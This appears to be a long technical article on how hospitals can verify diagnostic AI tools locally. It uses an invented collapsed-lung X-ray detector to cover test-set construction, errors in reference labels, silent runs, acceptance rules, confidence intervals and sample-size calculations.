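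CLIA would not cover the invented hospital's X-ray tool under either organisation's position, but broader proposals such as Herman's could cover it. The federal committee that advised on CLIA might have helped settle the question. It had AI on its agenda in April 2024 (CDC, 2024), but the government eliminated the committee in 2025, according to Dark Daily.

### Where AI differs from a laboratory test

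Laboratories can buy material with a known cholesterol level, but nobody sells a certified reference for a collapsed lung. The CLIA regulations (eCFR) require a laboratory that has no control material for a test to find another way to detect errors and monitor performance. Laboratories that identify parasites must keep a reference collection of slides or photographs to compare with patients' specimens. A hospital could use a set of its own chest films, with agreed readings, in much the same way.

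This solution depends on experts agreeing, so it should work better for bleeding in the brain than for sepsis, which has several competing definitions. Even with agreed diagnoses, a laboratory has to decide what to compare. William Jeck, a pathologist at Duke University, asks in Albert whether it should compare the software's answer with a pathologist's reading of the glass slide, or compare pathologists reading on screen with and without the software. The first comparison measures the software alone, while the second measures whether it helps pathologists.

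An AI tool's accuracy also depends more on the patients it is used on. A cholesterol analyser makes the same chemical measurement on everyone's blood, and the verification rule mentions the laboratory's patient population only in connection with reference intervals. The collapsed-lung tool's accuracy varies with the mix of patients. CMS lets manufacturers supply samples for verification, but if the AI vendor supplied the films, the tool could reach 90% even if it performed poorly on the hospital's own patients.

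The same problem can arise when an AI system uses laboratory results as inputs. ADLM notes that two methods can give different numbers for the same substance even when both are accurate. A model trained on one laboratory's results may therefore be wrong about patients whose blood was tested at another.

Herman argues that this dependence on local conditions is the reason to check locally. "Medicine is practiced locally," Herman told Penn LDI, and CLIA has decades of experience with local regulation. This is a convincing case for testing on site, but it doesn't justify copying a laboratory's sample sizes. A few samples of known concentration can show whether a chemical measurement is accurate across its range, but a hospital's patients, machines and degrees of collapse vary too much for a few films to represent them.

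Changes to software are harder to notice than changes to laboratory supplies. Chemicals arrive in numbered batches, and the regulation requires laboratories to check each new batch or shipment. But a vendor can update AI software over the network without anything arriving at the hospital. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* warns that performance may change after such an update, or when the patients, the workflow or the laboratory's equipment changes.

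Laboratories' daily controls offer a partial answer. For a yes-or-no test, laboratories normally run one sample known to be positive and one known to be negative on each day they test patients. Running two films with known results through the collapsed-lung tool each day would show if it had stopped working, but not if its sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%. Rerunning a larger fixed set would reveal more. If the software normally gives identical scores to identical files, a single changed score is evidence that something in the system has changed. Hanna told Albert that the University of Pittsburgh already checks several pathology models this way each month, comparing their output with the original results. A fixed set can't detect a change in the patients, because its cases stay the same.

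A tool can also pass every laboratory-style check and still be of little use. At Emory University, doctors largely ignored a model's alerts about bleeding in the brain, according to radiologist Judy Gichoya in Albert. Many of the alerts could have been correct, but they were for hospital patients who had just had surgery, so their doctors already expected to see blood. Laboratory regulation has a similar gap. AMP wants CLIA to require laboratories to show that the tests they develop are clinically meaningful as well as analytically accurate, which it says good laboratories already do.

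The laboratory system has its own gaps. Simple tests such as home pregnancy tests are exempt from these verification duties, and so is any test system that a laboratory was already using before April 24, 2003. Herman accepts that the system isn't perfect but told Penn LDI that "the oversight is so much higher than in most of medicine." Critics are likely to object to the cost and the burden on innovation, and the proposal describes funding as unresolved. To limit the burden, ADLM proposes matching the requirements to the risk, so that a scheduling tool would need far less scrutiny than one that influences a diagnosis.

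Even without new legislation, hospitals could put one person in charge of approving an AI tool, as laboratories do with new tests. ADLM observes that responsibility for a hospital's AI is often divided among clinical departments, IT staff, researchers and the vendor. A laboratory can't begin reporting results from a new test until its director has reviewed and approved the verification. The invented hospital could give one radiologist the same authority over the collapsed-lung tool, including the power to keep it switched off.

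## Building the local test set and its reference answers

Whoever approves the invented hospital's tool needs a set of local films and a reliable reference answer for each one. Poor choices of films or reference answers can shift the measured sensitivity by tens of percentage points, so the hospital should settle both before anyone runs the software.

### Intended use, eligible cases and sampling

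The hospital starts by writing down which patients and machines the tool is for, and what happens after it flags a film. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) say in *The Challenge Dataset* that this step is often overlooked. These choices determine which films are eligible for the test. If the hospital wants the tool to find collapses nobody knows about yet, the test should exclude follow-up films of patients already under treatment. Those films are the easiest positives to collect, and excluding them would bring prevalence below 2%. The figures below assume that the hospital wants every chest film read.

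*Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises collecting every case from a set period, at the point in the workflow where the software would receive it. Artefacts and odd-looking cases stay in if they will also occur in use. If a hospital drops its blurred and rotated films, the test will be easier than real use.

If a full period yields too many films, the hospital can take consecutive films until it has enough, or draw at random from a whole year. Both methods stop staff from choosing films they remember, which tend to be textbook examples. A random draw covers winter and summer, while a consecutive series is easier to organise and audit. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a consecutive series of 1,357 surgical patients that included everyone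 who met criteria fixed in advance.

### Adding positives and weighting them back

A thousand consecutive films from the invented hospital would include about 20 collapsed lungs, too few to measure sensitivity well. The hospital can enrich the sample by searching its reports for more cases. At 800 positive films a year, it would find another 180 in about three months of reports. It should include all of them or a random selection.

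The enriched set has far too many positives, so the raw share of correct flags is misleading. To correct it, the hospital gives each positive film a weight of 20/200, or 0.1, because 200 tested films now stand for the 20 in the ordinary sample. Suppose the tool performs exactly as claimed:

| Invented example | Films tested | Flagged | Weight | Flags after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a collapsed lung | 200 | 180 | 0.1 | 18 |
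| Without one | 980 | 49 | 1 | 49 |
| All | 1,180 | 229 | | 67 |
| Share of flags that are correct | | 79% | | 27% |

Sensitivity and specificity need no such correction, because each is calculated from one row of the table. But sensitivity does need correcting if the hospital oversamples one kind of positive. Suppose it tests the tool on 100 small collapses and 100 large ones, and the tool finds 80 of the small and 98 of the large. The raw sensitivity is 89%. If only 30% of local collapses are small, the tool's sensitivity at the hospital is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 98%, or about 93%.

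Weighting works only if someone has recorded how each case entered the set. *RadPRISM* (2026), for example, records that 134 of the 200 radiology reports in its reader study came from a random draw and 66 from a targeted search for rare entries.

But weighting can't correct a biased search. Reports mention only the collapses that a radiologist noticed, so a set built from them leaves out those that radiologists missed, which the tool may miss too. The hospital can find some of these by looking for patients whose CT scan, taken within a day of the film, showed a collapse.

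### Obtaining the reference answers

The easiest reference answer to obtain is the report already on file. Sanayei's group warns that reports often omit findings the radiologist thought irrelevant, and *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* criticises studies that treat historical labels as definitive. Reports by radiologists who had seen the tool's output are worse, because they may repeat it.

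A better method is double reading, in which two radiologists read each film without seeing the tool's output or each other's answer, and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles disagreements. It also helps to hide the original diagnosis from the readers, as was done with the pathologists in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026). The hospital should keep the readers' separate answers, since their rate of disagreement gives some idea of how reliable the final reference answers are.

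Some X-rays have no clear answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) used 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, half of them labelled as showing arthritis. A radiologist and two trainees graded the X-rays without seeing the labels, then discussed the ones they disagreed on. They judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. Their grading changed the study's conclusion about whether AI advice helped 51 high-school students read the X-rays. The advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the public labels. Against the panel's answers on the other 27 X-rays, accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

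The panel wasn't clearly a better reference than the labels. Before the meeting, its members agreed on whether a film showed arthritis with a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the study shows why a deployer should decide in advance how to handle indeterminate cases. Baltay and his co-authors calculated their results three ways: leaving those films out, counting them all as negative, and counting them all as positive. If a tool passes all three ways, the indeterminate films don't affect the verdict.

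### How wrong answers distort the result

When a condition is rare, even a small error rate in the reference answers can badly distort measured sensitivity. Suppose the invented hospital tests 10,000 unselected films, and its reference answers are wrong for 5% of films with the condition and 5% of films without it.

| Invented example | Labelled as collapsed | Labelled as not collapsed |
|---|---|---|
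| 200 films with a collapsed lung | 190 | 10 |
| 9,800 films without one | 490 | 9,310 |
| All films | 680 | 9,320 |

A perfect tool would flag 190 of the 680 films labelled as collapsed, so its sensitivity would appear to be 28%. Its apparent specificity would be 99.9%. The vendor's tool, with a true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, would also flag some of the wrongly labelled films, so its sensitivity would appear to be 29%, slightly better than the perfect tool's and too close to distinguish the two.

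Nearly all the damage comes from healthy films with a positive label. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found the same effect when they simulated software that extracts labels from radiology reports. At 10% prevalence, a perfect model's apparent sensitivity fell to about 53% when the labelling software wrongly marked 10% of the healthy cases. (The paper's abstract gives an error rate of 5%, at which the figure would be 69%.)

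The hospital should therefore spend its second readings on the films labelled positive. If another reader with the same error rate checks all 680, and only those that both readers call collapsed keep the label, about 181 real collapses and 25 false ones remain. The perfect tool would then appear 88% sensitive. Real readers would probably remove fewer false labels, because a skin fold that fools one may fool the other. Enriching the test set with positives also helps. With 200 positives and 980 negatives, the perfect tool would appear 79% sensitive at the original 5% error rate.

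Rechecking only the films on which the tool and the reference disagree favours the tool, because every correction to the reference turns an apparent error into a success, while films on which both are wrong stay uncorrected. Any second reading should follow a rule that doesn't depend on the tool's output.

If better answers aren't available, statistical methods can allow for the errors. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) distinguishes true from "apparent" sensitivity, which is what a tester measures against a fallible reference. When the tool and the reference make their mistakes independently, the two are related by:

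apparent sensitivity = (prevalence × a × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × b × (1 − specificity)) / (prevalence × a + (1 − prevalence) × b)

Here *a* is the share of true cases that the reference labels positive, and *b* is the share of non-cases that it labels positive. With a matching equation for specificity, a statistician who knows *a* and *b* can solve for the true figures.

Independence is a strong assumption, especially for a tool trained on radiologists' reports. In the invented example, the vendor's tool would appear 25% sensitive if it and the reference never erred on the same film, and 99% sensitive if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The 2022 paper derives the range of true values that fit the data instead of a single, falsely precise figure.

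Other approaches use more than one reference. A composite reference combines several sources by a fixed rule, such as counting a collapse as present if either CT shows it or both readers see it. Latent class analysis treats the truth as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of agreement among several readers or tests. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites reviews of both methods and provides a web tool for visualising the problem of an imperfect reference. Latent class models need assumptions about how the readers' errors are related, so a small hospital project would usually do better to pay for more careful reading.

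### Locking the analysis plan

Before running the tool, the hospital should write and date a plan that specifies the software version and threshold, the eligible films, the reference rule, the treatment of indeterminate films, and the acceptance criterion. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), for example, chose thresholds on old cases, then applied them unchanged to new consecutive ones. If a hospital picks the threshold that works best on its test films, it needs fresh films to measure how well that threshold performs.

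The plan must also cover films for which the tool returns no result. Suppose the tool fails to process five of the 200 collapses and flags 180 of the other 195. Its sensitivity is 92% if the hospital excludes the failures and 90% if it counts them as misses. Counting them as misses is more realistic, because a film without a result doesn't move up the queue.

### Selective checking, leakage and repeated patients

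A common mistake is to check only the cases the system flags. In a year, the invented tool would flag 2,680 films, 720 of them correctly. If nobody looked for collapses among the other 37,320, the hospital would find no misses and might conclude that sensitivity was 100%.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to checking the records that AI systems produce, recommends reviewing a sample of non-detections too. This is right, but when cases are rare, finding even a few misses takes a lot of reviewing. The 80 missed collapses are about one in 470 unflagged films, so a random thousand would contain about two. The hospital would estimate sensitivity at 95% if it happened to find one and at 83% if it found four. An enriched set of known positives gives a much steadier estimate.

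User feedback has a similar bias. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports 638 ratings of AI reports at the Montreal Heart Institute, 78% of them positive. The ratings covered only 15% of the reports, and clinicians looked more often at flagged cases and at those where they disagreed with the software. Kadoury's team warns against treating such agreement rates as accuracy.

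Another danger is leakage, meaning that the system may have had access to information it won't have in use. The clearest case is a vendor that trained its model on the hospital's own films, perhaps through a public collection the hospital once contributed to. Homeyer and colleagues advise testing on different patients from different sites, because models can learn the peculiarities of a site's images. A deployer can't use a different site, since its own is the one it cares about, but it can ask the vendor where the training data came from and test on films from patients who weren't in it. A good result would then be fair evidence about this hospital but weak evidence about hospitals in general. The deployer should also keep the test films away from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the next version to them.

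Inputs can also reflect a clinician's suspicion. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from ordinary leakage, in which a prediction uses information that was recorded later, such as a discharge code. An order for a blood culture is already in the record when a sepsis model runs, so using it is not ordinary leakage, but the order shows that a doctor is already worried. The paper cites models that used only administrative data and staff activity, with no vital signs or laboratory results, and came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record.

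A local test can check for this by scoring only the predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected the condition. The original Epic sepsis model fell below chance on a test of this kind, but the revised model's AUC barely changed, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. On chest films, the equivalent clue is a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A tool that had learned to recognise tubes would do well on treated patients but might miss new cases.

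Several films from one patient also give less information than the same number from different patients. If the hospital's 200 positive films came from 50 people with four films each, and results within a patient had a correlation of 0.5, they would give about as much information as 80 independent films (200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)). *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows with surgical videos that ignoring such grouping can understate uncertainty. The simplest remedy is to use one film per patient, chosen by a fixed rule.

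### Two published procedures

Sanayei's group built a test set at Trillium Health Partners, a Canadian community health system that takes about 40,000 chest X-rays a year. The software they tested sorts films into normal and abnormal so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first. For their set of 410 films, they took the 250 most recent without selection and added 160 chosen to be difficult or risky. The chosen films included 40 of poor quality, 40 with critical findings, 20 with unusual findings and 20 with a single finding. The remaining 40 showed a collapsed lung, half with a chest tube and half without, to test for the shortcut described above.

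On the 250 unselected films, sensitivity was 75.2% (95% interval 66.8% to 82.4%) against a claimed 95.9%, and specificity was 82.9% against a claimed 93.4%. Part of the gap may come from films with abnormalities other than the ten kinds the software was designed to detect. On the critical, unusual and single-finding films, sensitivity was 50% to 52.5%. These films were chosen to be hard, and the researchers rightly reported them separately. A radiologist then reviewed individual errors and found that the software had missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency.

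The researchers estimated that radiologists could collect over 80% of such a set in six months, and 96% in a year, by marking films as they worked. They also suggested a rule of thumb of about 1% of a year's films, but had not tested it elsewhere. The rule wouldn't suit the invented hospital, because 400 ordinary films at 2% prevalence would contain eight collapsed lungs, whereas about half of Trillium's films were abnormal.

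Pathologists have a more formal procedure for a different question, which is whether they reach the same diagnosis from a scanned slide as from the glass slide under a microscope. *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022) sets out the College of American Pathologists' guideline. A laboratory tests at least 60 cases that reflect its routine work, plus 20 for each further application, such as special stains. The same pathologist reads every case both ways, in random order, with at least two weeks between the readings.

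The 60-case figure comes from published studies. Average agreement was 93% in studies with about 64, 231 or 767 cases, so it was no higher in the larger sets. It was 85% in studies with fewer than 60 cases, but only two studies were that small. The two-week gap is a compromise. In one experiment, pathologists recognised 40% of cases after two weeks and 31% after four. Yet agreement was almost the same in studies with gaps of two to eight weeks (93.2%) and longer ones (93.3%). Under the guideline, laboratories should look for the cause if agreement falls below 95%, but 95% is not a pass mark.

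The guideline excludes automated image analysis, and its figure of 60 cases shouldn't be applied to AI. Sixty consecutive films from the invented hospital would probably contain only one collapsed lung. The random order and the gap between readings are still worth copying when radiologists reread films or read the same films with and without the tool.

### Retrospective tests and silent runs

Everything so far can be done with stored cases. A retrospective test like this is quick and can include every positive in the archive. But stored data may differ from what the system receives live. A silent run also tests the live connection. The system should stay unchanged throughout, as *STEP* (2026) specifies.

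Models often perform worse in silent runs than on past data. *DEPLOYR* tested 12 models that predict laboratory results, and their AUCs were generally several points lower in the silent runs. One likely reason was that some information in the hospital's data warehouse wasn't available at the moment of prediction. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys whose AUC fell from 0.90 on stored cases to 0.50 on 523 kidneys in its first silent run, where it classed every kidney as obstructed. The developers used the run to find the problems and improve the model.

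The same thing happens outside diagnosis. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over 5,882 live appointments. The model relied most heavily on whether staff left the reason for the appointment blank. Staff left it blank for about 13% to 15% of appointments in most training years, but later for only 5% to 6%.

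A silent run also shows how often the system fails to return a result. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 jobs failed over about six weeks because the studies sent to the software didn't contain the heart-artery images it needed. Someone assembling a retrospective set would probably have left those studies out.

A silent run collects positives slowly. Two weeks at the invented hospital would bring about 1,500 films and 31 collapsed lungs, and it would take three months to reach 200 collapsed lungs. Prevalence may also shift. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of 375 live cases had the outcome, compared with 20.3% in the retrospective test. Because staff never see the output, a silent run also can't show whether they would ignore correct flags or trust wrong ones.

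*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines, and researchers described and justified the evaluations in widely different ways. The invented hospital could sensibly start with an enriched retrospective test to measure sensitivity, then run the tool silently for a few weeks to check the live feed, the number of flags and the failures. The tool would not influence radiologists' reports from those weeks, so the reports could serve as a first set of reference answers.

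## Accuracy: the acceptance rule and the number of cases

Once the hypothetical hospital has its films and reference answers, it must decide what score counts as a pass. Suppose the vendor claims that the tool finds 90% of collapsed lungs, but in the hospital's test it finds 17 of 20, or 85%. The tool would pass under one common acceptance criterion and fail under another. The hospital must choose the criterion and the number of films to test before it sees any results.

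### The claim rule and the minimum rule

A tool that finds 90% of collapsed lungs in the long run won't find exactly 18 in every group of 20. Westgard and Westgard (2021), in *Validation of Performance of Qualitative Tests*, compare this variation to flipping a fair coin, where 20 flips can easily give anything from 30% to 70% heads.

The claim rule allows for chance by failing a tool only if its score is significantly worse than the claim. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the tool will find 15 or fewer of 20 collapses 4% of the time, and 16 or fewer 13% of the time. The verification limit is the worst local result still statistically compatible with the claim, which is 16 correct with the usual 5% cut-off. Laboratories take a similar approach to verification. CLSI's *Verification of Performance of a Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Implementation Guide* tells them to confirm that a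 test performs consistently with its developer's claims, and to set acceptance criteria from the package insert before they start.

This rule limits the chance of failing a tool that meets its claim (false rejection) to 5% or less, but it doesn't limit the chance of passing a tool whose true performance is inadequate (false acceptance). A tool with a true sensitivity of 75% would miss 200 collapses a year at the invented hospital instead of 80, yet it has a 41% chance of passing by finding 16 or more out of 20. The rule also makes a test with fewer cases easier to pass. On five films, three correct answers would be enough. In *Clinical vs. statistical significance*, Alp, Tran and colleagues (2025) warn laboratories that a small sample can miss a meaningful discrepancy, and that staff may then wrongly assume two methods agree.

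The minimum rule puts the burden of proof on the tool. The hospital first sets a minimum, the lowest true performance at which it would still use the tool. It passes the tool only if the lower confidence bound on the local result is above that minimum. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) recommends this approach for diagnostic accuracy studies in general.

Statisticians use the same logic in a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than an old one by less than a stated margin. The researchers assume that the new drug is worse by at least that margin unless they find strong evidence otherwise. If the hospital's minimum is 80%, the margin is the ten points between that minimum and the vendor's claim. The hospital assumes that the tool's sensitivity is 80% or lower until the films show otherwise, whereas under the claim rule it assumes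 that the vendor is right.

The two errors also harm different people. False acceptance harms patients whose collapses go unflagged, and they had no part in the purchase. With false rejection, the vendor loses a sale and the hospital loses a useful tool, though patients also lose if the tool would have helped them. The table shows how often each error occurs under each rule when the vendor claims 90% and the minimum is 80%.

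| Collapsed lungs tested (invented example) | Claim rule: pass mark | Tool with true 75% passes | Tool with true 90% fails | Minimum rule: pass mark | Tool with true 75% passes | Tool with true 90% fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 41% | 4% | 20 | 0.3% | 88% |
| 50 | 41 | 16% | 2% | 45 | 0.7% | 38% |
| 82 | 69 | 3% | 3% | 72 | 0.3% | 19% |
| 200 | 173 | under 0.1% | 4% | 170 | under 0.1% | 1% |

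A tool tested on 20 films must get a perfect score to pass the minimum rule, and even a tool that meets its claim does so only 12% of the time. This gives vendors a reason to want a larger test, but under the claim rule a vendor with a weak product does best with a small one.

With 200 films, the claim rule becomes the stricter of the two. A score of 171 is high enough to show that a tool is better than 80%, but too low to fit a claim of 90%. The hospital could reasonably switch the tool on and complain to the vendor. This is the practical difference between validation and verification, so it makes sense to write both pass marks into the plan and use the minimum rule to decide whether to use the tool and the claim rule to decide whether to believe the vendor.

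If the local score had to equal or beat the claim, a tool that performs exactly as claimed would fail 32% of the time on 20 films and 44% of the time on 200. More testing makes this rule worse, because the probability that chance alone puts the score below the true value rises towards one half.

The tool must also meet a minimum specificity. Korevaar's group notes that a target for sensitivity alone is usually pointless, because anyone can meet it by lowering the threshold until the tool flags nearly everything. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes the standard approach, an intersection–union test, in which each figure must beat its own minimum. The hospital can allow a 5% error on each without raising the overall risk of false acceptance above 5%, since an inadequate tool must still pass the test on a measure where it falls short. But requiring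 both also makes a good tool more likely to be rejected. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only about a 64% chance of passing both. The easiest remedy is to test many films without a collapse, which the hospital has in abundance.

### Confidence intervals for a local score

For a proportion such as sensitivity, the Wilson method gives a good confidence interval even with small samples. If the tool gets a share *p* of *n* films right, the interval is:

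(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a two-sided 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. If the tool finds 45 of 50 collapses, the score is 90% and the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the tool might be better than the vendor claims or just below the hospital's minimum.

The choice of interval method can determine whether a borderline result is accepted. The simplest textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 82% to 98% for the same result. Its lower limit is too optimistic, and after a perfect score it gives an interval of zero width. The Clopper–Pearson method, which *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* uses for its tables, works directly from binomial probabilities and gives 78% to 97%.

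The hospital also has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided bound. The minimum rule concerns only the low end, so a hospital that accepts a 5% risk of false acceptance should use a one-sided 95% bound, with *z* at 1.645. For 45 of 50, that bound is 81%, and the tool passes. The tool fails if the hospital uses the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval, which is 79% and carries only a 2.5% risk of false acceptance. Either bound is defensible if the hospital chooses it in advance. The pass marks in this section use the one-sided 5% level and exact binomial probabilities.

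Intervals narrow slowly as cases accumulate. *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* (Serdar, Cihan and colleagues, 2020) lists the 95% intervals around a score of 80%: 56% to 94% with 20 cases, 71% to 87% with 100, and 76% to 83% with 500. It also gives the number of cases needed for a chosen margin, such as 139 positives to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five points. This is a good way to plan a study that only has to report a figure, but it's less suitable for a pass-or-fail decision. With 139 positives, the two-sided interval for a tool that truly reaches 90% starts at around 85%, so there is only about an even chance of showing that the tool is better than 85%.

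### How many collapsed lungs the hospital needs

To plan an accept-or-reject test, the hospital sets both error rates. Suppose it wants a tool with the minimum 80% accuracy to have only a 5% chance of passing, and a tool with the claimed 90% accuracy to have an 80% chance, which is the test's power.

With *n* positive films, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2)/√n, or 0.4/√n, for a tool at 80%, and 0.3/√n for one at 90%. The pass mark has to be 1.645 standard errors above 80%, so that only 5% of tools at the minimum reach it. It also has to be 0.842 standard errors below 90%, so that 80% of tools at the claim reach it. Together these two distances must fill the gap between 80% and 90%:

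0.10 = (1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.3) / √n

This gives √n = 9.10 and n = 82.9, so the hospital needs 83 films showing a collapsed lung. At 2% prevalence, finding them would take about 4,150 consecutive films on average, or five to six weeks' work. To be 90% sure of finding 83, the hospital would have to plan for about 4,750 films. Enriching the sample with positive cases found in old reports is much quicker.

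The calculation above uses a normal approximation. Exact binomial probabilities give a sample of 82 films with a pass mark of 72, and a power of 81%. With 83 films, the power falls to 79% because the tool may still miss only ten. Power keeps falling slightly with each added film until 88, when an eleventh miss is allowed and power rises to 83%. The hospital should therefore choose the number of films and the pass mark together.

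| True sensitivity, assumed equal to the claim | Minimum to exclude | Positives, normal approximation | Positives, exact | Pass mark, exact | Consecutive films at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 184 | 179 | 168 | 8,950 |
| 95% | 85% | 60 | 59 | 55 | 2,950 |
| 90% | 85% | 283 | 281 | 249 | 14,050 |
| 90% | 80% | 83 | 82 | 72 | 4,100 |
| 90% | 75% | 42 | 45 | 39 | 2,250 |
| 85% | 75% | 103 | 103 | 85 | 5,150 |

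The number of films needed depends most on the gap between the claim and the minimum. Raising the minimum from 80% to 85% more than triples it. The calculation assumes that the tool performs as claimed on local films. If its true sensitivity at the hospital is 86%, the tool is good enough for a department that needs 80%, but it has only a 39% chance of passing on 82 films. The hospital would need about 250 positive films to give that tool an 80% chance of passing.

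A study needs far more cases when a test's true sensitivity is only slightly above the minimum acceptable level. In *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study*, Vardanega, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026) planned a British study of a new prenatal blood test for sickle cell disease, with a minimum sensitivity of 96% and a target of 90% power. If the test's true sensitivity were 96.5%, the study would need 12,448 affected fetuses. At a prevalence of 3.94% among women who had screened positive as carriers, it would have to include 315,824 pregnancies, about 50 times the number of such women in England each year. If the true sensitivity were 99%, it would need only 225 affected fetuses and 5,709 pregnancies.

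The team suggests planning on the higher figure if early studies support it. The condition matters because assuming a higher sensitivity shrinks the planned sample without improving the test. If the true sensitivity is lower than assumed, the study will probably end without a clear answer.

The normal approximation breaks down in the team's stricter scenario, which sets a minimum of 99%. The formula gives 268 affected fetuses even for a perfect test, but by the exact calculation, 268 correct answers out of 268 don't quite exclude 99% at the 5% level. The study would need 299 affected fetuses.

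AI researchers have begun to use the minimum rule too. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for letting hospitals accept an AI system's most confident diagnoses without a doctor's review. The procedure scores each case by how well the evidence supports a diagnosis and takes the top half. It allows automatic acceptance only if the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound on the accuracy of those diagnoses is at least 95%. To measure how often the procedure's decisions were right, the researchers randomly split each data set 200 times, made the decision on one part and checked it on the other.

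On the records of 181 liver cancer patients, the top half of diagnoses were 98.9% correct, yet the system passed in only 28% of the splits. Each decision rested on about 60 accepted diagnoses, so few that a single error was enough to fail the system. The team also tried a looser bound, with about 84% confidence, on a version of the records without the radiologists' conclusions. On those records, the system's accuracy was 94.5%, just short of the target. The looser bound wrongly passed it in 22.5% of splits, compared with 1.5% for the 95% bound. A hospital that wants fewer false rejections should therefore collect more cases before it considers relaxing the bound.

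### Setting the minimum acceptable performance

The minimum depends on how much harm the hospital will tolerate, so no formula can set it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) makes this argument about the EU's AI Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems but gives no number. In the paper's example, a system that detects skin cancer should do better than dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but a lower standard may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. The minimum rule is one way to allow for uncertainty in the measured accuracy, a question the paper leaves open.

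At the hypothetical hospital, the minimum depends on what happens to films that the tool doesn't flag. If radiologists still read them in the normal order, a patient whose collapsed lung the tool misses waits about as long as today. If radiologists stopped reading them, the same miss could leave the collapse untreated, and a minimum of 80% would be indefensible.

One practical method is to count errors in patients instead of percentages. The hospital sees 800 collapsed lungs a year, so each point of sensitivity represents eight patients, and a tool with 80% sensitivity would miss 160. Vardanega's group set its minimum accuracy this way. Its expert advisers would accept at most nine missed sickle cell cases a year in England. They also wanted at least a quarter of positive results to be correct, because a fetus has a one-in-four chance of the disease when both parents are carriers, which is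 when the current programme offers further testing. These limits led to a minimum sensitivity of 96.0% and a minimum specificity of 88.5%. Allowing only two missed cases raised the minimum sensitivity to 99.0%.

A limit on workload or treatment can set the minimum specificity. Korevaar and his co-authors describe a study of children with sore throats, 35% of whom were expected to have a bacterial infection. The researchers wanted no more than 40 in every 100 children to receive antibiotics. A rule that found 85% of the infections would lead to 30 justified prescriptions. That left at most ten for the 65 uninfected children, which requires a specificity of about 85%. If the invented hospital's radiologists would tolerate eight false alarms a day, or 2,920 a year among 39,200 films without a collapse, the minimum specificity is 92.6%. If that is rounded up to 93%, testing it against a claim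 of 95% would take about 910 films without a collapse, fewer than the 980 in the enriched set described earlier.

The hospital can also start from current practice. Reinke and colleagues recommend comparing a system with human experts, with how much those experts disagree, and with the existing workflow. The hospital could score its own radiologists' original reports against the same reference answers it uses for the tool. Korevaar and colleagues say a tool meant to replace a reader should at least match that reader's sensitivity and specificity. In some fields, doctors have already agreed on a limit for missed cases. For example, when a test rules out a blood clot in the lung without a scan, no more than 3% of those patients should be found to have a clot over the next three months, which was the failure rate of an older imaging test.

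Researchers can also ask the doctors who will act on the result what error rate they would accept. In one survey that Korevaar's paper cites, 67 of 84 paediatricians would accept missing no more than 5% of streptococcal throat infections. These answers are useful, but asking only about misses doesn't show how many false alarms the doctors would accept in exchange.

Two more formal methods build on that exchange rate. Both start from the lowest probability of disease at which acting on a flag is worthwhile. If the radiologists would interrupt their work for a flag only if it had at least a 20% chance of being right, they are treating one real collapse as worth four false alarms.

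Korevaar's paper describes a method by Pepe and colleagues that turns this threshold into a minimum likelihood ratio. The odds of a collapse have to rise from 1:49 before the flag to 1:4 after it, which requires a likelihood ratio of 12.25. The vendor's claimed figures give 18. A tool with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of at least 93.5%. But a tool that found only one collapse in ten could pass if it hardly ever raised a false alarm, so the hospital needs a separate minimum for sensitivity.

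Decision-curve analysis uses the same threshold to calculate a net benefit, here for a year:

net benefit = correct flags − false flags × threshold / (1 − threshold)

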